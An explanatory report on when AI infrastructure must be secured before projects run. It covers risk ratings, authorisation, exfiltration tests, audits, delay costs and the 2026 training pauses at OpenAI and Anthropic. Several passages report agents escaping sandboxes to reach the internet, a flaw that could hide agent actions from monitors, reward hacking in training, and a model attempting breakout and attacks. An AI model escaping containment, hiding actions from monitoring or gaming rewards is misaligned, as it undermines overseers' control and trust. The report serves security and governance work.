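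A project's risk is a good reason to vary its security requirements, but its capacity to meet them is a more doubtful one. A small laboratory with dangerous model weights is as attractive to a thief as a large one, and its lack of security staff makes theft easier. Moving such a project to an operator that already has the necessary controls would be safer than relaxing the rules. Public programmes could help by reserving part of their secure facilities for small teams.

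Projects are often under-protected because the person who fills in the form chooses too low a security rating. Project leaders usually know their data best, but they also want quick access and few restrictions, so they have a reason to rate it low. Instead of asking them for a rating, the operator can ask factual questions, such as whether the data describes identifiable people or whether an agent will run code it has written itself. Someone outside the project should then set the rating and check a sample of projects later.

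A low rating can also be an honest mistake. A dataset without names may look harmless, but it may identify people once a researcher combines it with another that contains birth dates and postcodes. The combined data needs a new rating.

### When a project changes

Under NIST's control on categorisation, reproduced in *RA-2 Security Categorization*, organisations revisit ratings throughout a system's life. A yearly review suits stable projects, but some changes should trigger an immediate review, such as new sensitive data, a new outside partner, internet access for an agent, a jump in the model's test results, or a decision to use a research model for real patients.

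When a project's rating goes up, moving it to a stronger enclave doesn't remove the old checkpoints, backups and token files from its previous location, and former team members may still have working credentials. The operator should copy the files to the enclave, check their hashes, delete the originals and issue new credentials. It should also examine the old location's logs, because the enclave can't protect a copy that someone has already stolen.

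Ratings can also go down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they no longer need to be kept secret, so the operator can move them out of the enclave and free the space for another project. The official copy still needs protection against tampering because thousands of people may download it. The training data may also remain confidential.

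## Whether infrastructure must be secured before projects run

Security controls take longer to put in place than to choose, so some are often still missing when a project is ready to start. Someone then has to decide whether it may run anyway. US federal agencies have a formal procedure for this decision. Frontier AI developers worked out much of theirs during 2026, partly after their own agents had broken out of test environments.

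### Assessment and authorisation

The federal procedure starts with an assessment by people who did not build the system. They read its documentation, interview the staff who run it and test its controls, then report which controls are missing or don't work. The system's owner then writes a plan that gives each weakness a repair date and a responsible person.

A named senior official reads the report and the plan and decides whether the system can run. It stays off unless the official signs an authorisation to operate, which accepts the remaining risk for the organisation. Naming one person makes it harder for a weakness to remain because everyone assumed that someone else had accepted it. This arrangement works badly if the official answers to the people who want the run to start.

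The official has to consider which controls failed, as well as how many. Suppose 280 of the moderate baseline's 287 controls work. The cluster may be ready if the other seven concern paperwork, but if one of them is the rule that blocks outbound traffic, the cluster isn't ready for any project with weights worth stealing.

The official can also approve a system with conditions. A cluster that still lacks a cap on outbound data might open for 90 days to projects with public data and open models, while protected weights stay elsewhere. Such an approval should lapse by itself, because people tend to renew temporary arrangements. If an unrepaired weakness gives attackers a 1% chance of breaking in each month, the risk over three months is about 3%. If the official keeps renewing the approval for two years, the risk becomes

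1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

An assessment also describes the cluster only as it was on one day, and staff later add machines, install packages and connect new services. Automatic checks can compare the current settings with the approved ones every night and raise an alarm about a new administrator account or a changed firewall rule, but they can't find a weakness that was already in the approved settings.

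### Exfiltration tests

An assessor can confirm that a firewall rule exists without knowing whether a thief could get around it. An exfiltration test, in which staff try to send a large harmless file out of the network, can help settle this if they record how much gets through and how long it takes someone to notice.

If every attempt fails, the chance of success may still be above zero. Assume that the n attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. After n failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below

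1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 30 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be almost 10%, and after 300, about 1%. These figures apply only to attackers who are no better than the testers.

The nearest public example is an exercise in September 2026, in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring systems noticing. This narrow claim does not rule out difficult routes. The exercise also tested whether agents could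 get out, not whether a human intruder could copy terabytes of weights.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem, but no new version had come out. An assessor who checked only for the latest release and known flaws would have found nothing wrong.

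### Outside audits

When a company tests itself, it chooses what to test and what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception.

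Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. AAL-2 involves more access and less reliance on the company's statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Officials who want certainty before authorising a run can't yet get it from an auditor.

They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a cluster has no route to the internet might assume that its package service has none either. If someone connects that service to the internet, the finding should expire the same day, even if the next audit is months away. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

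Outside reviewers have found problems that a developer had missed. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. Verification matters because agents had got out again through OpenAI's rebuilt package service within two days in July.

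### Four positions on what comes first

People who agree about which controls a project needs can still disagree about when it needs them.

| Position | What must be ready before the run | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure everything first | Every planned control | No valuable asset sits behind a missing control | The list keeps growing, so the run may never start |
| Secure what each project needs first | The controls that match the project's rating | Low-risk work does not wait | It fails if the rating is wrong or projects can reach each other |
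| Run while improving | Basic controls | Staff learn from real work and lose little time | An attacker may arrive before the repair |
| Build slow parts early, activate the rest later | Buildings, chips and vetted staff, with the strictest rules still switched off | Strong protection within months of a decision | The money may be wasted, and weights may leak before activation |

Securing everything before projects run suits a small system that rarely changes, such as RAND's design for a site that only runs finished models. On a research cluster, what needs securing changes each time a researcher adds a tool.

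Under the second position, a university could open the general part of a new cluster to students in the first week and admit the hospital's patient records months later, once the enclave that will hold them has passed its assessment. The login system and any other service that both parts share must meet the hospital's standard from the beginning, because otherwise opening early puts the hospital's project at risk.

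Every operator keeps improving security to some extent while projects run, because software always needs patches. Operators also find problems during real jobs that they could not have predicted when planning. The difficulty is deciding which security controls can wait until after projects start.

### The SL5 Task Force's lead-time argument

Thiergart and colleagues focus on controls that take years to arrange because, they warn, developers cannot retrofit them quickly when the need becomes urgent. A developer that prepares these controls early keeps the option of activating SL5 within six months, which is the task force's goal.

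Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every six months. If a developer needs three years to build everything, it must start when its models have reached

2^(−36/6) = 1/64

of the dangerous level, when few managers would take the danger seriously. If the slow parts already exist and activation takes six months, it can wait until its models reach half that level.

Nevo applies the same reasoning at the national scale, arguing that making the tools available does not by itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet. He proposes small government-backed pilot sites that could run models but not pre-train them. These would test the technology and serve as emergency facilities for models found after training to need strong protection. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

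The plan is weakest during the six months of activation, because the weights stay where they are and a spy who learns of the plan has a reason to copy them before the move. If the spy already has a copy, the new building protects only later models. The capability could also decay while unused, as vetted employees leave and equipment ages. A developer could reduce these risks by moving its most valuable weights first and by rehearsing the move each year with a small model run under the full rules for a week.

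Nobody has yet shown that a developer can activate SL5 in six months, and some of the necessary technology is still missing.

### Losses that are permanent and protections that are not

The argument for securing infrastructure before projects run is mainly that nobody can take back stolen weights. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so when it is out of date, even though a stolen copy loses commercial value as better models appear. If that value halves every six months, a copy stolen today will be worth a quarter as much in a year.

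A developer can reverse many other losses. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing its tasks. It went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarded three days of reinforcement learning and changed the training environments. It lost only time and computing power. The risk of permanent loss therefore justifies having protections in place before dangerous weights exist, but not delaying every project until every control is ready.

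How early a control is needed doesn't depend simply on its cost. A shielded building is expensive and slow to build, but the retrofit MIRI designed suggests that operators could add some shielding to an existing site. Logs are cheap and quick to set up, but operators can't create them for past events. An operator that starts recording access to checkpoints in the third month can't find out who copied one in the first. The same is true of records of where training data came from. Both controls belong at the start of any project, even if its other protections come later.

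### Capabilities that appear during training

A developer may learn very late how much protection a model needs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from the previous few days' evaluations. It promised stronger protection and encryption for model weights, but Astra's weights already existed.

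Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the same problem with later models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him predicting further transformative capabilities. He admits that he can't say what they will be and that current tests may not cover them.

This uncertainty weakens the case for securing only what each project needs, because the rating may be too low. But it isn't a reason to wait until developers know more, because they can learn some of it only by training. They can compromise by training in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Small runs may still miss an ability that appears only in a large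 one.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a total cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimates that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

Some controls also continue to add to computing costs after the run restarts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model rather than updating it) that it monitors. If the monitored inference made up half of a training run's computing, the monitoring would add about 10% to the whole run.

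An invented example shows how to compare delay with risk. A developer is ready to start a large training run and has three choices.

| Choice | Cost of the delay | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | $0 | 4% |
| Two weeks of partial work | $40 million | 2% |
| Eight weeks of full work | $160 million | 1% |

If a breach would cause a loss of X million dollars, the expected costs in millions are

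0.04X, 40 + 0.02X and 160 + 0.01X.

Partial work costs the same as starting now when the loss is $2 billion (0.02X = 40). Full work is better than partial work when the loss is above $12 billion (0.01X > 120).

| Loss from a breach | Start now | Partial work | Full work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | **$40 million** | $60 million | $170 million |
| $5 billion | $200 million | **$140 million** | $210 million |
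| $20 billion | $800 million | $440 million | **$360 million** |

If the only options compared are full work and no work, full work is worthwhile above about $5.3 billion. Between that figure and $12 billion, this comparison would lead to an eight-week delay when a two-week delay would be better.

The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If partial work cut the risk only to 3%, it would break even at $4 billion, and full work would be better above $6 billion.

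The example assumes that the security work benefits only one run, but a better network also protects later runs. If the work protected four equally risky runs, the thresholds would fall to $500 million and $3 billion. The example also assumes that security work stops when the run starts, but a developer could finish the remaining controls during the run. X may leave out harm to other people. Finally, a 1% chance of losing $20 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $200 million, but a $20 billion loss could bankrupt the company.

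The same method can be used to estimate the value of building early. Suppose a shielded building and special chip features cost an extra $300 million now, and without them the developer would later wait two years for SL5. At $20 million a week, as in the example, the wait would cost about $2.1 billion, so building early pays if the chance of needing SL5 is above 14%. In practice, a developer without the building would probably run its model with weaker protection instead of waiting two years, so the benefit of building early would be a lower risk of theft rather than time saved.

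For most shared clusters, it makes sense to start by securing what each project needs, to turn on logging before anyone runs anything, and to leave minor controls for later. A developer that expects to hold dangerous models should also fund the security measures that take a long time to put in place, because it must decide on them before it knows whether it needs them.

### If rivals do not wait

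A delay costs more if competitors keep working. Suppose half the delay cost in the example comes from losing ground to a rival. If both companies agreed to wait, the delay would cost each only $20 million for partial work and $80 million for full work. The thresholds would fall to $1 billion and $6 billion, so the same company with the same security staff would reasonably do more security work.

Nevo describes this as a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if others don't follow. He adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the developer's profits would not fall in peacetime.

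For a similar reason, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It did so in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned from the case where one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while the others carry on.

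The argument has some force if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. The argument also applies mainly to long, complete stops, because a rival gains little from a two-week delay, especially if it has to fix similar weaknesses of its own.

### Anthropic's freeze and reassigned engineers

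Anthropic stopped parts of its work after February but did not call it a general pause. In early April, it started a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Mythos had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed date here because a team can't meet them just by waiting.

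Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the simulated tasks on which its models practise. The company was producing them faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and required each repaired one to pass a new certification.

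Certification depends on the judgment of human reviewers, who still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Both efforts began before Anthropic disclosed its July incidents, and neither covered the part of its work where the incidents happened. The company says it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In August it therefore paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. By 31 August most of these environments had resumed, but some were still paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

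These pauses fit poorly with Anthropic's statement, reported on 19 August in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had slowed some of its development and testing.

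In an article on OpenAI's later proposals, the Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had also postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incident.

### OpenAI's pauses and the migration of Astra

After discovering the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload, in effect authorising projects one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

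The pause of Astra work on 7 August was also selective. Forlini notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pause development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI interpreted this commitment narrowly and let work continue where the controls were already in place.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Prioritizing that work limits one harm of delay, because a general stop would also have held up research that might show whether it was safe to resume.

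However, safety work can also be risky. That summer Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how badly it would behave, and the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It could not reach any real systems because another AI model was simulating the results of all its actions. An operator that prioritizes safety research should give it first access to the secure environment rather than let it run before controls are in place.

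According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, and held back some smaller experimental runs for longer.

The new requirements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, had its agents attack the defences, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

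| Work stopped in 2026 | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | New certification for each repaired environment |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
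| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | A working classifier or manual review |
| OpenAI: its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Repairs after attacks by its own agents |

The table shows that developers can stop expensive work and restart it within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the work was safe to restart, because each company set its own conditions and decided when it had met them. All these pauses involved software, staff time or training tasks, so none tested whether a developer could quickly obtain the shielded buildings or special chips that SL5 requires.

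### Safety cases for training runs

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed using safety cases as a more formal way to decide whether a training run may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, and to release.

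Unlike a checklist, a safety case connects each claim to evidence. Suppose a team claims that no agent in a run can reach the internet. The team's evidence might be the network settings and 300 failed escape attempts. It might assume that every service the agents can use is also offline, and that the model in the run is no better at hacking than the model that made the attempts. A reviewer can challenge each part, and the argument fails if an assumption is false.

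OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases a goal to work towards, and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

The procedure has several checks on the team that wants to train. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders for research and safety then review the case together with the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If someone finds a new flaw that might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected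 run at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run is a stronger check than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority would do so only half the time. The reviewers aren't fully independent, because they read the same document and work for the same company. OpenAI would also make senior leaders responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews, but this helps only if those reviews reward them for stopping a bad run as well as for finishing a good one.

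The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. They also focus on misbehaving models. An operator could make a convincing case that a run's agents will stay in their sandboxes even if a human spy could easily steal its checkpoints. The operator would need a separate argument about theft.

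The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the procedure would be enough but thinks it would be a vast improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review these decisions, so the company has not clearly promised that anyone outside management will check each one.

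### Proposals for common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they have better ways to monitor AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a fuller proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind its competitors.

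The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can usually forecast perplexity from small training runs more reliably than they can forecast a specific ability such as hacking, so a company might learn before a run that its infrastructure needs stronger protection.

Perplexity is difficult to compare between companies, however. Its logarithm is the model's average surprise per token:

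log-perplexity = total surprise / number of tokens.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average surprise per token for the same skill. For example, two models might predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total surprise of 900. The model that splits the text into 1,300 tokens would score 0.69, inside the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, while the model that splits it into 1,600 tokens would score 0.56 and seem to have gone far past that range.

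Dividing by the number of words would solve this problem if everyone used the same text, but not the others that InfoCom mentions in its report on OpenAI's proposals. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to form a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could agree on what a developer must prove before a run, but it would need auditors to check the proof and a way to stop a member that failed. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
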